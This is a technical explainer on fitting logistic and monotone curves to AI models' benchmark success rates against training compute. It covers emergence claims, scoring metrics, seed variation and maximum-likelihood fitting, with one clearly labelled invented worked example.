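# Logistic curves and monotone regression for AI success rates against compute, and what each assumes about thresholds

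## Success rates, resources and three meanings of "threshold"

Testers often run several AI models of different sizes on the same task to find out how performance changes with scale. They usually plot one point per model, with training compute on the horizontal axis and the share of attempts that succeeded on the vertical axis. A handful of widely spaced points is seldom enough to tell whether the ability appeared gradually or suddenly, or at what scale. The answer depends heavily on the curve the analyst draws through the points, and the common ways of drawing one rest on different assumptions about its shape.

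A test of multi-step reasoning in Korean is a typical case. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) plots the scores of 19 language models against training compute. Scores stay near zero up to about 2×10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary sums and products of a computation), then surge between two neighbouring models, Exaone3.5-32B and Qwen2.5-14B. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, an approximation that *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses for its own estimates. Qwen2.5-14B has 14 billion parameters to Exaone3.5-32B's 32 billion, but it had three times as much training text, so it took only about 1.3 times the compute. A reader cannot tell from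 the graph alone whether the apparent threshold reflects an ability that sets in within a remarkably narrow band of compute or some other difference between two models from different companies.

The answer matters for forecasting because a developer who can foresee an ability has time to build tests and safeguards. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies partly on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computation, research effort and data. According to the plan, less predictable improvements require wider safety margins.

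### What goes on the two axes

A success rate is the probability that a system completes a task. Testers estimate it from repeated pass-or-fail attempts, so seven passes in twenty attempts give an estimate of 0.35. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and its published score is usually an average over those questions.

The horizontal axis shows the resource, which may be training compute, model size, the amount of text the model has trained on so far, or the time a system spends on a task. Plots against compute and model size tend to look similar because, as *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) points out, most developers have increased the two roughly in proportion.

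Compute figures are often estimates. Where a developer publishes too little, the research institute Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using an S-shaped curve fitted to models of known compute. In checks against known values, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Plotting scores against these inferred figures partly reproduces the S-shape used to infer them. Errors in compute also shift thresholds along the compute axis. Epoch AI puts Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9×10^24 FLOP, so if the 14-billion-parameter version had a similar amount of training text, the surge on the Korean graph probably belongs at about a tenth of the compute shown.

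Charts usually show compute on a logarithmic axis because its range is so wide. Equal distances on this axis represent equal factors, so the step from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP is as long as the step from 10^25 to 10^26. According to Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. On a linear axis from zero to that value, GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP, would sit 4% of the way across, and a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would be indistinguishable from zero. In the formulas below, x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, so one unit of x is a tenfold increase in compute, or a decade.

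Both families of curve usually assume that success is monotone in the resource, meaning that it never falls as the resource grows, but real scores sometimes do fall. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models across six benchmarks and found that base models, which have not yet had further tuning by their developer, often score lower than base models with less compute. Among tuned models, scores near the top of the range at each level of compute rose much more consistently, so how well the assumption holds depends on which models are included.

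### The logistic curve

An analyst who makes a parametric fit fixes the curve's formula in advance and uses the data only to estimate a few numbers in it. In a nonparametric fit the data set the shape. Isotonic regression, the standard nonparametric method for monotone data, finds the never-decreasing sequence of values that lies closest to the observed success rates. The standard parametric choice is the logistic curve:

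p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(x − m)))

Here p is the success rate, m the midpoint and b the slope. At x = m the exponential equals 1, so p is one half. The curve is symmetric about that point, so the success rate a given distance above the midpoint exceeds 50% by as much as the rate the same distance below falls short of it. Each tenfold increase in compute, or decade, multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e^b, and at the midpoint p rises at a rate of b/4 per decade. Success goes from 10% to 90% over about 4.4/b decades, which means about 160 times as much compute when b = 2 and less than three times as much when b = 10.

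For many tasks, the logistic curve needs two more numbers, a floor and a ceiling, because guessing on a four-choice test earns 25% and flawed questions may keep every model below 100%. The curve then runs between those limits, and its midpoint is halfway between them. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, the midpoint is at a 60% success rate, and the curve reaches 50% with less compute.

### Crossing points, steep rises and jumps

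People use the word "threshold" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The most modest meaning of "threshold" is a crossing point, the resource at which the success rate reaches a chosen level. *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026) defines it as the input x* at which a curve m(x) equals a constant c, and traces how such inputs have been estimated in calibration, toxicology and break-even analysis. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses crossing points to date what language models learn during training. It fits a logistic curve with a floor and a ceiling to the scores of an open model, OLMo-2-7B, against the logarithm of training tokens, then reads off where the curve passes preset levels. One measure reached 70% at 76 billion tokens (95% interval 66 to 88 billion), and a second only at 338 billion (254 to 480 billion).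 These dates are useful, but they don't imply that the change was sudden, because a straight line also has crossing points.

The level is also a choice. A logistic curve crosses level c at m + ln(c/(1 − c))/b, so with b = 2, raising the level from 50% to 80% moves the "threshold" to about five times as much compute. The order in which abilities appear can also depend on the definition. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared that order across 36 pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.86 when a skill counted as present at a success rate of 50%, but 0.53 when the cutoff was half of maximum performance.

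A logistic curve's midpoint is the point where it crosses the halfway level. Every rising logistic curve has one, however gradual the rise, so finding one is not evidence of an abrupt change. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) fits S-curves to scores over the course of training and calls the midpoint the location of the "phase transition". Whether the change is abrupt enough to deserve that name depends on the slope, which the paper also estimates.

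A steep rise is a stronger claim, that the success rate increases continuously but mostly within a narrow range of the resource. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* described roughly this pattern when it defined abilities as emergent if performance stays near random up to "a certain critical threshold of scale" and then rises well above random. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) read such points off graphs, at about 10^22 FLOP for arithmetic and 10^24 FLOP for a test of word meaning in context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) keeps this usage and also reports the objection that the suddenness may come from how testers score the answers.

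Nobody has set a standard for what counts as a narrow range of compute. Google DeepMind's researchers searched the literature for rises from chance to above 90% and found only a few. Their two examples are GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems, where the rise came with more than ten times the compute, and GPT-4 on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where it came with an estimated tenfold increase. A logistic curve with b = 4.4 goes from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in compute. The real rises may well have been narrower, because without a model in between, we can't tell where in the interval they happened.

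The strongest claim is that the success rate has a discontinuity, or jump, where it takes one value just below some amount of the resource and a different value just above it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe a "discontinuous relationship" between scale and performance on certain tasks. Taken literally, that is a jump, which a logistic curve cannot contain. The curve's gradient is b·p(1 − p), which never exceeds b/4, so a small enough step along the axis always produces a small change in success. As b grows, the curve approaches a step from 0 to 1, but it is continuous at every finite b, so fitting a logistic curve assumes from the start that there is no jump.

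If no models were tested in the range of compute where success rises, the data cannot rule out a steep logistic curve in favour of a jump. Suppose two models a factor of two apart in compute succeed 1% and 99% of the time. A logistic curve with b of about 31 and a step placed anywhere between the two models both fit these points. Ruan and colleagues describe the same problem in early graphs, where a smooth but rapid S-curve can look discontinuous because only five models are spread over many orders of magnitude. They used 77 models instead, and replaced raw compute with a measure of scale built from other benchmarks. Four tasks that earlier work had labelled emergent then followed smooth S-curves.

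It would be odd if a model with 1,000,000 parameters scored 50% and one with 1,000,001 scored 90%. Wei, one of the researchers behind the 2022 definition, grants in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that this objection is reasonable in theory, but replies that developers do not train models at such fine spacing. He adds that even if a finer grid showed a smooth rise, nobody could predict that rise from the flat stretch below it. He is defending the idea that steep rises can be hard to foresee, which does not require jumps.

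### What the axis does to the curve

Steepness also depends on how the analyst draws the axis. Suppose the success rate on a task is proportional to training compute and reaches 1 at 10^26 FLOP, so that p = C/10^26. The table compares this with a logistic curve in log compute that has its midpoint at 10^26 FLOP and a slope of 2.3.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Success if p = C/10^26 | Success on the logistic curve |
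|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10^24 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10^25 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 10^26 | 1 | 0.5 |

On a linear compute axis, the proportional relation is a straight line, and each additional 10^25 FLOP adds ten percentage points. On a logarithmic axis, the same relation looks almost flat for the first two tenfold increases in compute and then rises steeply, because the first increase adds less than one point and the last adds ninety. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) used a similar straight line, Y = 25 + 0.3X, to argue that the thresholds in the emergence graphs might be an optical illusion.

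Wei replies that when he redrew one of the graphs on an ordinary axis, the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. He also defends the logarithmic axis as the natural one because developers scale by factors. Google's PaLM models, for example, had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The redrawn graph is the better reply because it shows that the axis does not explain every sudden rise. The straight line shows only that the axis could explain some, and Mind Matters does not claim to know which relation real models follow.

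Switching between the axes moves points sideways without changing their heights or order. A crossing point therefore stays at the same compute and a jump remains a jump, but a steep rise may look gradual. Stating steepness as a ratio of compute values is safer, because the ratio is the same on any axis. A success rate proportional to compute rises from 10% to 90% over a ninefold increase in compute, so a curve that needs a tenfold increase for the same rise is no steeper than a proportional one.

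The logistic curve's S-shape depends partly on plotting compute on a logarithmic axis. Written in terms of compute instead of its logarithm, the curve is p = 1/(1 + (M/C)^k), where C is compute, M is the compute at the midpoint and k is b divided by 2.3. If k is 1 or less, the curve has no S-shape on an ordinary axis. It climbs fastest at the start and then levels off. *EdgeBench* (2026), which tracks AI agents as they work on 134 tasks for hours at a time, uses this formula with time in place of compute and a ceiling on the score. The formula fits the average over all the tasks very closely for each of five models.

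The logistic column in the table is the case k = 1. Up to 10^25 FLOP it is nearly impossible to tell from the straight line, but at 10^26 FLOP the two are 50 percentage points apart. A tester whose largest model had 10^25 FLOP would have to distinguish a success rate of 10% from one of 9.1%. The tester would need more than four thousand independent attempts for that gap to be twice the typical sampling error.

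## How scoring, averaging and random seeds shape the curve before it is fitted

Collecting more attempts reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove the effects of the pass/fail rule, averaging across questions, or random variation between training runs. Any of these three can make gradual progress look sudden or sudden progress look gradual, and every curve fitted to the scores will reflect the distortion.

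The argument over sudden jumps in performance began with scoring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* plotted scores on an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks. Scores rose sharply at about 2×10^22 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 models, but not until about 10^23 for Google's LaMDA models. The paper warned that scoring without partial credit might disguise small, compounding improvements as emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, it also measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the correct text, and found that loss was already falling among small models whose scores had not improved.

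In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed a general explanation for sudden jumps in measured performance. They argued that the models' underlying error rates change smoothly with scale, and that the researcher's choice of metric produces the jumps.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose an answer has k parts and a model gets each part right with probability s, independently of the others. Exact match passes an answer only if every part is right, so the success rate is s^k. For ten parts, the success rates are as follows.

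| Chance of getting each part right (s) | Wrong parts per answer, on average | Exact-match success rate (s^10) | Chance that 100 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.006 | 55% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.028 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.107 | under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.349 | practically zero |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.599 | practically zero |

As s rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model's errors per answer fall from five to two, and its success rate rises by 11 percentage points. A further drop of 1.5 errors raises the success rate by another 49 points.

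Real scores can be read the same way. Berti and colleagues cite accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the cube roots give per-digit success rates of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Between the first two models, exact-match accuracy rises by 21 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, and the per-digit rate rises by 64. Between the last two, exact-match accuracy rises faster, by 64 points, while the per-digit rate slows to 44. The per-digit rates are inferred, so they show only that steady progress could underlie the jump.

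Exact-match scoring delays a rise more than it sharpens it. If the success rate on each part, s, follows a logistic curve with slope b, a ten-part answer reaches 50% only when s is 0.933, which is 2.6/b decades of compute past the midpoint. With b = 2, that is about 21 times as much compute. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 3.2/b decades instead of 4.4/b, and adding more parts never reduces it below about 3.1/b. With b = 2, the climb then takes a 40-fold increase in compute instead of a 160-fold one. A rise within a two- or threefold increase in compute needs some other explanation, unless the parts themselves improve that fast.

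In the model that Schaeffer and colleagues use as an illustration, requiring more correct tokens shifts the success curve without sharpening it. They take the chance of a correct token to be exp(−(N/c)^α), where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. Requiring L correct tokens multiplies the exponent by L, which has the same effect as increasing c and moves the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis. A range of model sizes that covered only the upper part of the original curve now covers a long flat stretch and the rise after it.

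The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is untrue. If one misunderstanding makes all ten parts wrong, the exact-match rate is closer to s than the formula predicts. If every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the exact-match rate equals s.

For their main test, Schaeffer et al. (2023) kept the outputs of four GPT-3 models fixed and changed only the scoring. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump, but token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, improved much more steadily. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities that earlier work had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the right option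 has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. That share would be weak evidence if testers scored most tasks with those two metrics anyway, so rescoring is a better test. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, a squared error on the probabilities the model gives to the options, the jumps went away. They also created jumps, for instance by counting the images a small network reconstructed to within a fixed error, although the error itself fell smoothly.

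Berti and colleagues object to scoring arithmetic by edit distance, which treats 2724 as nearly correct when the right sum is 9724, because only one digit differs. They also object that a logarithmic vertical axis makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. The second objection is fair, but the two largest GPT-3 models in the test had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and that gap is too wide for either side to show how sharp the rise was.

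Later work has found sharp rises that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, using both the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer. It plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of compute, and performance still rose sharply once loss fell below a threshold. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and others in which models learned facts from synthetic biographies mixed into web text. Sharp transitions with model size appeared even in validation loss, which has no pass mark. Berti and colleagues also cite a jump in French-to-English translation, but this is weaker evidence because it relies on BLEU, a score based on matching runs of words. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a small change in the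 per-token error rate changed BLEU sharply.

So the metric explains some of the reported jumps, but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that it explains them all, and they say outright that large models may have genuine emergent abilities.

### Success rates too small to see

The last column of the table shows a separate problem. A tester who makes 100 attempts will probably see no successes at s = 0.5 or s = 0.6, and will plot both models at zero. If the true success rate is p, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero successes in 100 attempts therefore rules out rates above roughly 3% but gives almost no information about rates below that. On most graphs, a hundredfold improvement from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in 1,000 looks like a flat line.

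*Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured low success rates by drawing many samples per task. In a pilot, small public models were given 41 puzzles in which a row of emojis stands for a film title. With one random sample per puzzle, as in the usual test, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both solved none, which hid a clear difference between them. With up to 100 samples per puzzle they solved 2 and 7 respectively, and with up to 10,000 they solved 31 and 38.

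The full method, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers to a question until a set number r have passed, usually one or two, or stops after about 100,000 samples if they haven't. It estimates the success rate as r divided by the expected number of samples. If the true rate is 0.001 and r is 1, averaging the sample counts before dividing gives the right answer in the long run, but averaging the individual ratios would overstate the rate about sevenfold.

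The team then trained its own models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and found success rates of around 10^−5 that rose steadily with size. On three tasks, log(−log p) fell in nearly a straight line against log N. Their best prediction used the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to estimate how the 2.4-billion model would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the model achieved 5.990%. For a second series of models, the HumanEval prediction was about 3% too high in relative terms, and on the emoji puzzles the method overshot by 19%.

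Scoring by exact match cannot bend that straight line. Since log(−log s^k) equals log k + log(−log s), requiring more correct parts only moves the line up. But Hu and colleagues found that the line did bend on four tasks where models had to follow deliberately odd patterns in a prompt, because success grew faster than the formula predicts. They call this emergence, although better measurement showed that success rose continuously instead of jumping from zero. Each task had only 20 questions, so the bend is somewhat uncertain.

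PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, because guessing alone produces passes. The difficulty on these tests is detecting a small gain above the guessing rate. With four options, guessing scores 25% on average, and a test needs about 7,500 questions for a score of 26% to be two standard errors above that.

### Many jumps can average to a smooth curve

Each multiple-choice question is scored as either right or wrong, but benchmark accuracy often rises smoothly because the questions do not all change from wrong to right at the same level of compute.

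Suppose each task in a benchmark goes from certain failure to certain success at its own amount of compute, its switching point. The average score at compute x is then the share of tasks whose switching points are at or below x, so the average curve is the cumulative distribution of the switching points. If there are many tasks and their switching points follow a bell-shaped distribution, the average is a smooth S-shaped curve. If that distribution is logistic, a logistic curve will fit the average almost perfectly, even though each task jumps straight from failure to success.

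The same holds when the individual curves are steep but continuous. If we treat the rate at which a curve rises as a probability distribution along the axis, the variance of the average curve is the typical task's own variance plus the variance of the midpoints. Suppose tasks have a slope of b = 10, so that each goes from 10% to 90% on less than three times the compute, and their midpoints are spread with a standard deviation of one decade. The average then needs roughly a 300-fold increase in compute for the same climb. Its slope depends mostly on how widely the midpoints are spread and hardly at all on how steep each task's curve is. A benchmark of identical tasks, each with a slowly rising curve, would give the same average. EdgeBench found a close fit for the average of its 134 tasks, which is compatible with either explanation. Only fits to individual tasks can distinguish the two.

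There is now good evidence that training contains many hidden steps. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the loss on individual tokens of a fixed text across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, dropped within a short stretch and settled on a lower plateau. They fitted an S-curve to each token and recorded the centre of the drop as its learning time. The drops had similar shapes whenever they occurred, and many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer later. Wang and colleagues could reconstruct the rate at which total loss fell with training steps, data and model size using one shared drop shape and the distribution of learning times. They studied loss, not success rates, but averaging works the same way for both. The individual drops are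 steep but have not been proven to be discontinuous.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) points out that predicting one piece of text may depend on several concepts that a model picks up at different times, so even a single example's loss curve can average over the separate steps and blur them. Splitting a benchmark into individual questions may therefore not be enough to reveal each step.

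Pooling models, like pooling tasks, can hide sharp jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a reanalysis by Sun and Wang of two sets of public leaderboard results, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. This is evidence against a universal threshold for each benchmark, but weaker evidence about whether any single family of models has one. GPT-3 and LaMDA began to improve sharply on arithmetic at amounts of compute about five times apart, and a curve through hundreds of families with different thresholds would be smooth even if every family's success rate jumped.

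Averaging can also hide opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. Their score was minus the squared gap between 1 and the probability a model gave to the right option, so 0 is perfect and an even guess among four options earns −0.56. On the easiest questions, performance rose with compute, fell back and then rose again. On the hardest, it fell first and rose later. Where one group improved while the other declined, the two roughly cancelled and the overall score stayed flat. The overall score began to rise at about the point where performance on the easy questions started to improve again. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six datasets. On MMLU and arithmetic, the overall score rose sharply past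 this threshold even under their continuous metric, while on a Persian question-answering task it rose smoothly.

They suggest that the hard questions contain a trap that only a somewhat capable model falls into. One question asks what the second law of thermodynamics says about where heat "doesn't" flow. Small models gave a probability of only 0.18 to the correct option, from cold to hot without external energy, and 0.29 to an option that would be right without the "doesn't". For the dip on easy questions, they point to double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

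Part of the early divergence may come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo ranked them by the scores of the same below-threshold models whose curves they then drew. The smallest models spread their probabilities almost evenly, so questions on which slightly larger models happened to be confidently wrong would land in the hard group and make its scores decline. Sorting does not obviously explain why scores on the easy questions dip before the threshold. If the pattern is real, a flat stretch in a benchmark average is poor evidence that nothing is changing. Success on some questions would also fall as compute grows, which a monotone curve rules out.

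### One training run per point

Training starts from random numbers and uses data in a random order. A seed is the number that fixes these choices, and two models that differ only in their seeds can end up with different abilities. Most scaling graphs show a single run at each size because training large models repeatedly costs too much.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 250 small models to count and 200 to add at each model size, each from a different seed. They then tested the models on longer problems than those in training. The adding models, for example, trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit ones. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of models that had learned a general method and another of models that mostly failed. With the same data and settings, performance jumped suddenly as model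 size increased for one seed and followed a nearly straight line for another.

The average score at a given size is then πh + (1 − π)l, where π is the share of runs that succeed, h is the typical score of a successful run and l is that of a failed one. With h = 0.95, l = 0.02 and π = 0.5, the average is about 0.49, a score that hardly any model gets. As size increases, π can rise gradually while each model still scores near h or near l. The most common result changes from failure to success once π passes about one half. Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern on the addition task, where the most common score jumped at a certain size while the share of runs scoring above 20% grew more gradually.

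Training only one model at each size can give misleading results. Suppose a tester trains one model at each of five sizes, and the chance of a successful run rises evenly: 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90%. The graph has a 57% chance of showing a single switch from failure to success, at a size that depends partly on luck. It has a 41% chance of showing a larger model failing where a smaller one succeeded. Isotonic regression would average away such a reversal, and a logistic curve would smooth over it, but the tester could not learn from either fit whether the reversal came from the seeds or from something else about the models.

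To check whether exact-match scoring caused the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token in each answer, which involves no pass mark. The addition models still formed two clusters. They also reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values 80 times, and each time continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU in the mixture, some models scored near zero and others at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The split remained when they measured loss, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). Loss on the training text itself formed one smooth cluster. However, the MMLU groups differed mostly in a rather modest ability, whether the model had learned to answer in the required format.

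In these experiments, successful adders appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and no seed worked below that minimum. The researchers take this minimum as the true capacity threshold, and it is well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Layers come in whole numbers, so the step from two to three is large, and no finer grid could show whether the change is continuous.

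The share of runs that succeed can also fall. On the counting task, average performance followed a U shape, worsening over part of the range as models got wider and then recovering. The dip came entirely from fewer runs succeeding, while the scores of the successful runs kept improving throughout.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same dependence on the random seed in language models trained normally from start to finish. They used the public Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size, and looked for the first saved checkpoint at which a model could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though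 the timing varied a great deal between seeds. The probability of the right answer stayed tiny and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. They also copied the attention patterns, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. This recovered most of the improvement, so the jump seems to reflect a real change inside the model. However, each task in this analysis was a single prompt, so a benchmark with many questions would spread the jumps out again.

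Ten thousand attempts on one model will measure its success rate very precisely but give no information about how another training run of the same size with a different seed would have turned out. In the example with π = 0.5, single runs have a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points, so about 20 training runs at one size are needed to bring the standard error of their average down to 10 points.

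## How a logistic curve is fitted to success data

Once a tester has a success rate for each model, fitting a logistic curve means choosing up to four numbers: a slope b, a midpoint m, a floor and a ceiling. Written out in full, the curve is

p(x) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−b(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute. To find the width of the rise, let q be the fraction of the distance from floor to ceiling that the curve has covered at x. Solving for x gives x = m + ln(q/(1 − q))/b. At q = 0.9 the logarithm is ln 9, or 2.197, and at q = 0.1 it is −2.197, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes 2 × 2.197/b, or 4.39/b decades. The floor and ceiling don't change this width, but they do change the success rates at either end of it. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, the climb runs from 32% to 88%.

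An analyst can estimate all four numbers or fix some in advance, for instance by setting the floor to the score expected from guessing. With only a few models, fixing a number makes the others easier to estimate, provided the fixed value is right.

### Maximum likelihood on six invented models

The data in this table are invented. Six models each make 20 attempts at a task they cannot pass by guessing, and each successive model was trained with ten times as much compute. The last column comes from a logistic fit with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1.

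| Training compute (FLOP) | Successes in 20 attempts | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 10^22 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10^23 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 10^24 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 10^25 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10^26 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The standard method for pass-or-fail counts is maximum likelihood. For any candidate curve, one can work out how probable the observed results would be if that curve were true, and the method picks the curve that makes them most probable. If a model makes n independent attempts, passes y of them and has a true success rate of p, its contribution to the logarithm of that probability is

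y ln p + (n − y) ln(1 − p)

apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the curve. The log-likelihood is the sum of these terms over all the models.

With the floor and ceiling fixed at 0 and 1, any local maximum of the log-likelihood is also the global maximum, but no formula gives its location. Software finds it by repeated approximation, usually with iteratively reweighted least squares. This method starts from a guess, approximates the problem as fitting a straight line on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), with each model weighted by n·p(1 − p), and uses the fitted line as the next guess. In the invented example, starting from a flat line gives slopes of 0.68, 0.86 and 0.88 in the first three rounds, and the slope hardly changes after that.

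The maximum-likelihood fit has a slope of 0.88 per decade of compute and a midpoint of 10^23.67, or about 4.7×10^23 FLOP. The fitted success rate rises from 10% to 90% over 4.98 decades, a 95,000-fold increase in compute, and reaches 90% slightly beyond the largest model's compute. The curve predicts exactly as many total successes as the testers saw, 57 out of 120. Every two-parameter logistic curve fitted by maximum likelihood matches the observed total, so this match is no evidence that the curve has the right shape.

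### Least squares, and how much the ends count

Many benchmark results come as an average score with no record of individual attempts, or with partial credit that makes successes hard to count. Analysts then usually fit the curve by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared gaps between observed and fitted scores. On the six invented rates, least squares gives a slope of 0.84 and a midpoint of 10^23.79, about 1.3 times the compute of the maximum-likelihood midpoint.

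Maximum likelihood and ordinary least squares give different fits because they weight the points differently. With 20 attempts, an observed rate has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but only about 5 points if it is 5%. A ten-point gap between the observed rate and the curve is therefore unremarkable in the middle of the curve but fairly surprising near the bottom. Maximum likelihood accounts for this, and also gives more weight to models with more attempts. Least squares treats a ten-point gap the same everywhere. Near the floor and ceiling, changing the midpoint or slope barely moves the curve, so points there have little influence on a least-squares fit.

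Maximum likelihood gives more weight to the ends of the curve, which makes it sensitive to stray failures. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success, a single failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, about as much as ten failures at 50%. In a least-squares fit to success rates out of 20 attempts, the same failure counts as an error of about five percentage points. A mislabelled question that a strong model is marked as failing can therefore flatten a maximum-likelihood curve whose ceiling is fixed at 1. Allowing a lower ceiling removes the problem, but it adds a parameter to estimate and may give the log-likelihood several peaks.

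### Error bars and overdispersion

A sharper peak in the log-likelihood means that the data determine the curve more precisely. In the invented example, the standard error of the slope is 0.16, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 1.19, so the width of the rise could be from 3.7 to 7.7 decades. The midpoint could be from 1.5×10^23 to 1.5×10^24 FLOP.

Those intervals assume 120 independent attempts. But a tester might have given each model four tasks and five attempts at each, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The success rates then vary more than they would if the attempts were independent, which statisticians call overdispersion. If the correlation between two attempts at the same task is ρ, the variance of each success rate is 1 + (5 − 1)ρ times as large. With ρ = 0.5 the variance triples, so 20 attempts give about as much information as seven independent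 ones, and the error bar on each rate should be 1.7 times as wide.

A common correction estimates the extra variation from the scatter around the curve. The analyst squares each gap between observed and predicted successes, divides it by the variance expected if attempts were independent, adds up the results, and divides the total by the number of models minus the number of fitted parameters. A value near 1 would indicate no overdispersion. Here the value is 7.5/4, or about 1.9. Multiplying the standard errors by the square root of 1.9 extends the interval for the width to roughly 3 to 10 decades.

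With six models, the correction is unreliable. Independent attempts from the fitted curve would produce at least this much scatter about 11% of the time, and a curve of the wrong shape would also produce scatter. The correction reflects differences between training runs, because a lucky seed moves one model away from the curve, but it may not reflect an unlucky choice of tasks. If all six models were tested on the same four unusually hard tasks, their success rates would all be too low, and the midpoint would shift without adding much scatter.

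### When the best slope is infinite

Suppose the six models had instead scored 0, 0, 0, 20, 20 and 20. With the midpoint at 10^23.5, these exact results have a probability of 4% at a slope of 5, 76% at a slope of 10 and 99.8% at a slope of 20. Every increase in the slope improves the fit, so no finite slope is best. As the slope grows, the curve approaches a step, which fits perfectly wherever it falls between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP.

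Statisticians call this separation. Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that at least one maximum-likelihood estimate in a logistic regression is infinite exactly when the data are separated, according to *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018). For a rising curve with compute as the only predictor, the slope is finite only if some attempt succeeded at less compute than another attempt that failed. One model with mixed results is not enough. If the scores were 0, 0, 0, 8, 20 and 20, the best curve would still be a step at exactly 10^24 FLOP, passing through 40% there. Least squares also gives an infinite slope for both sets of scores.

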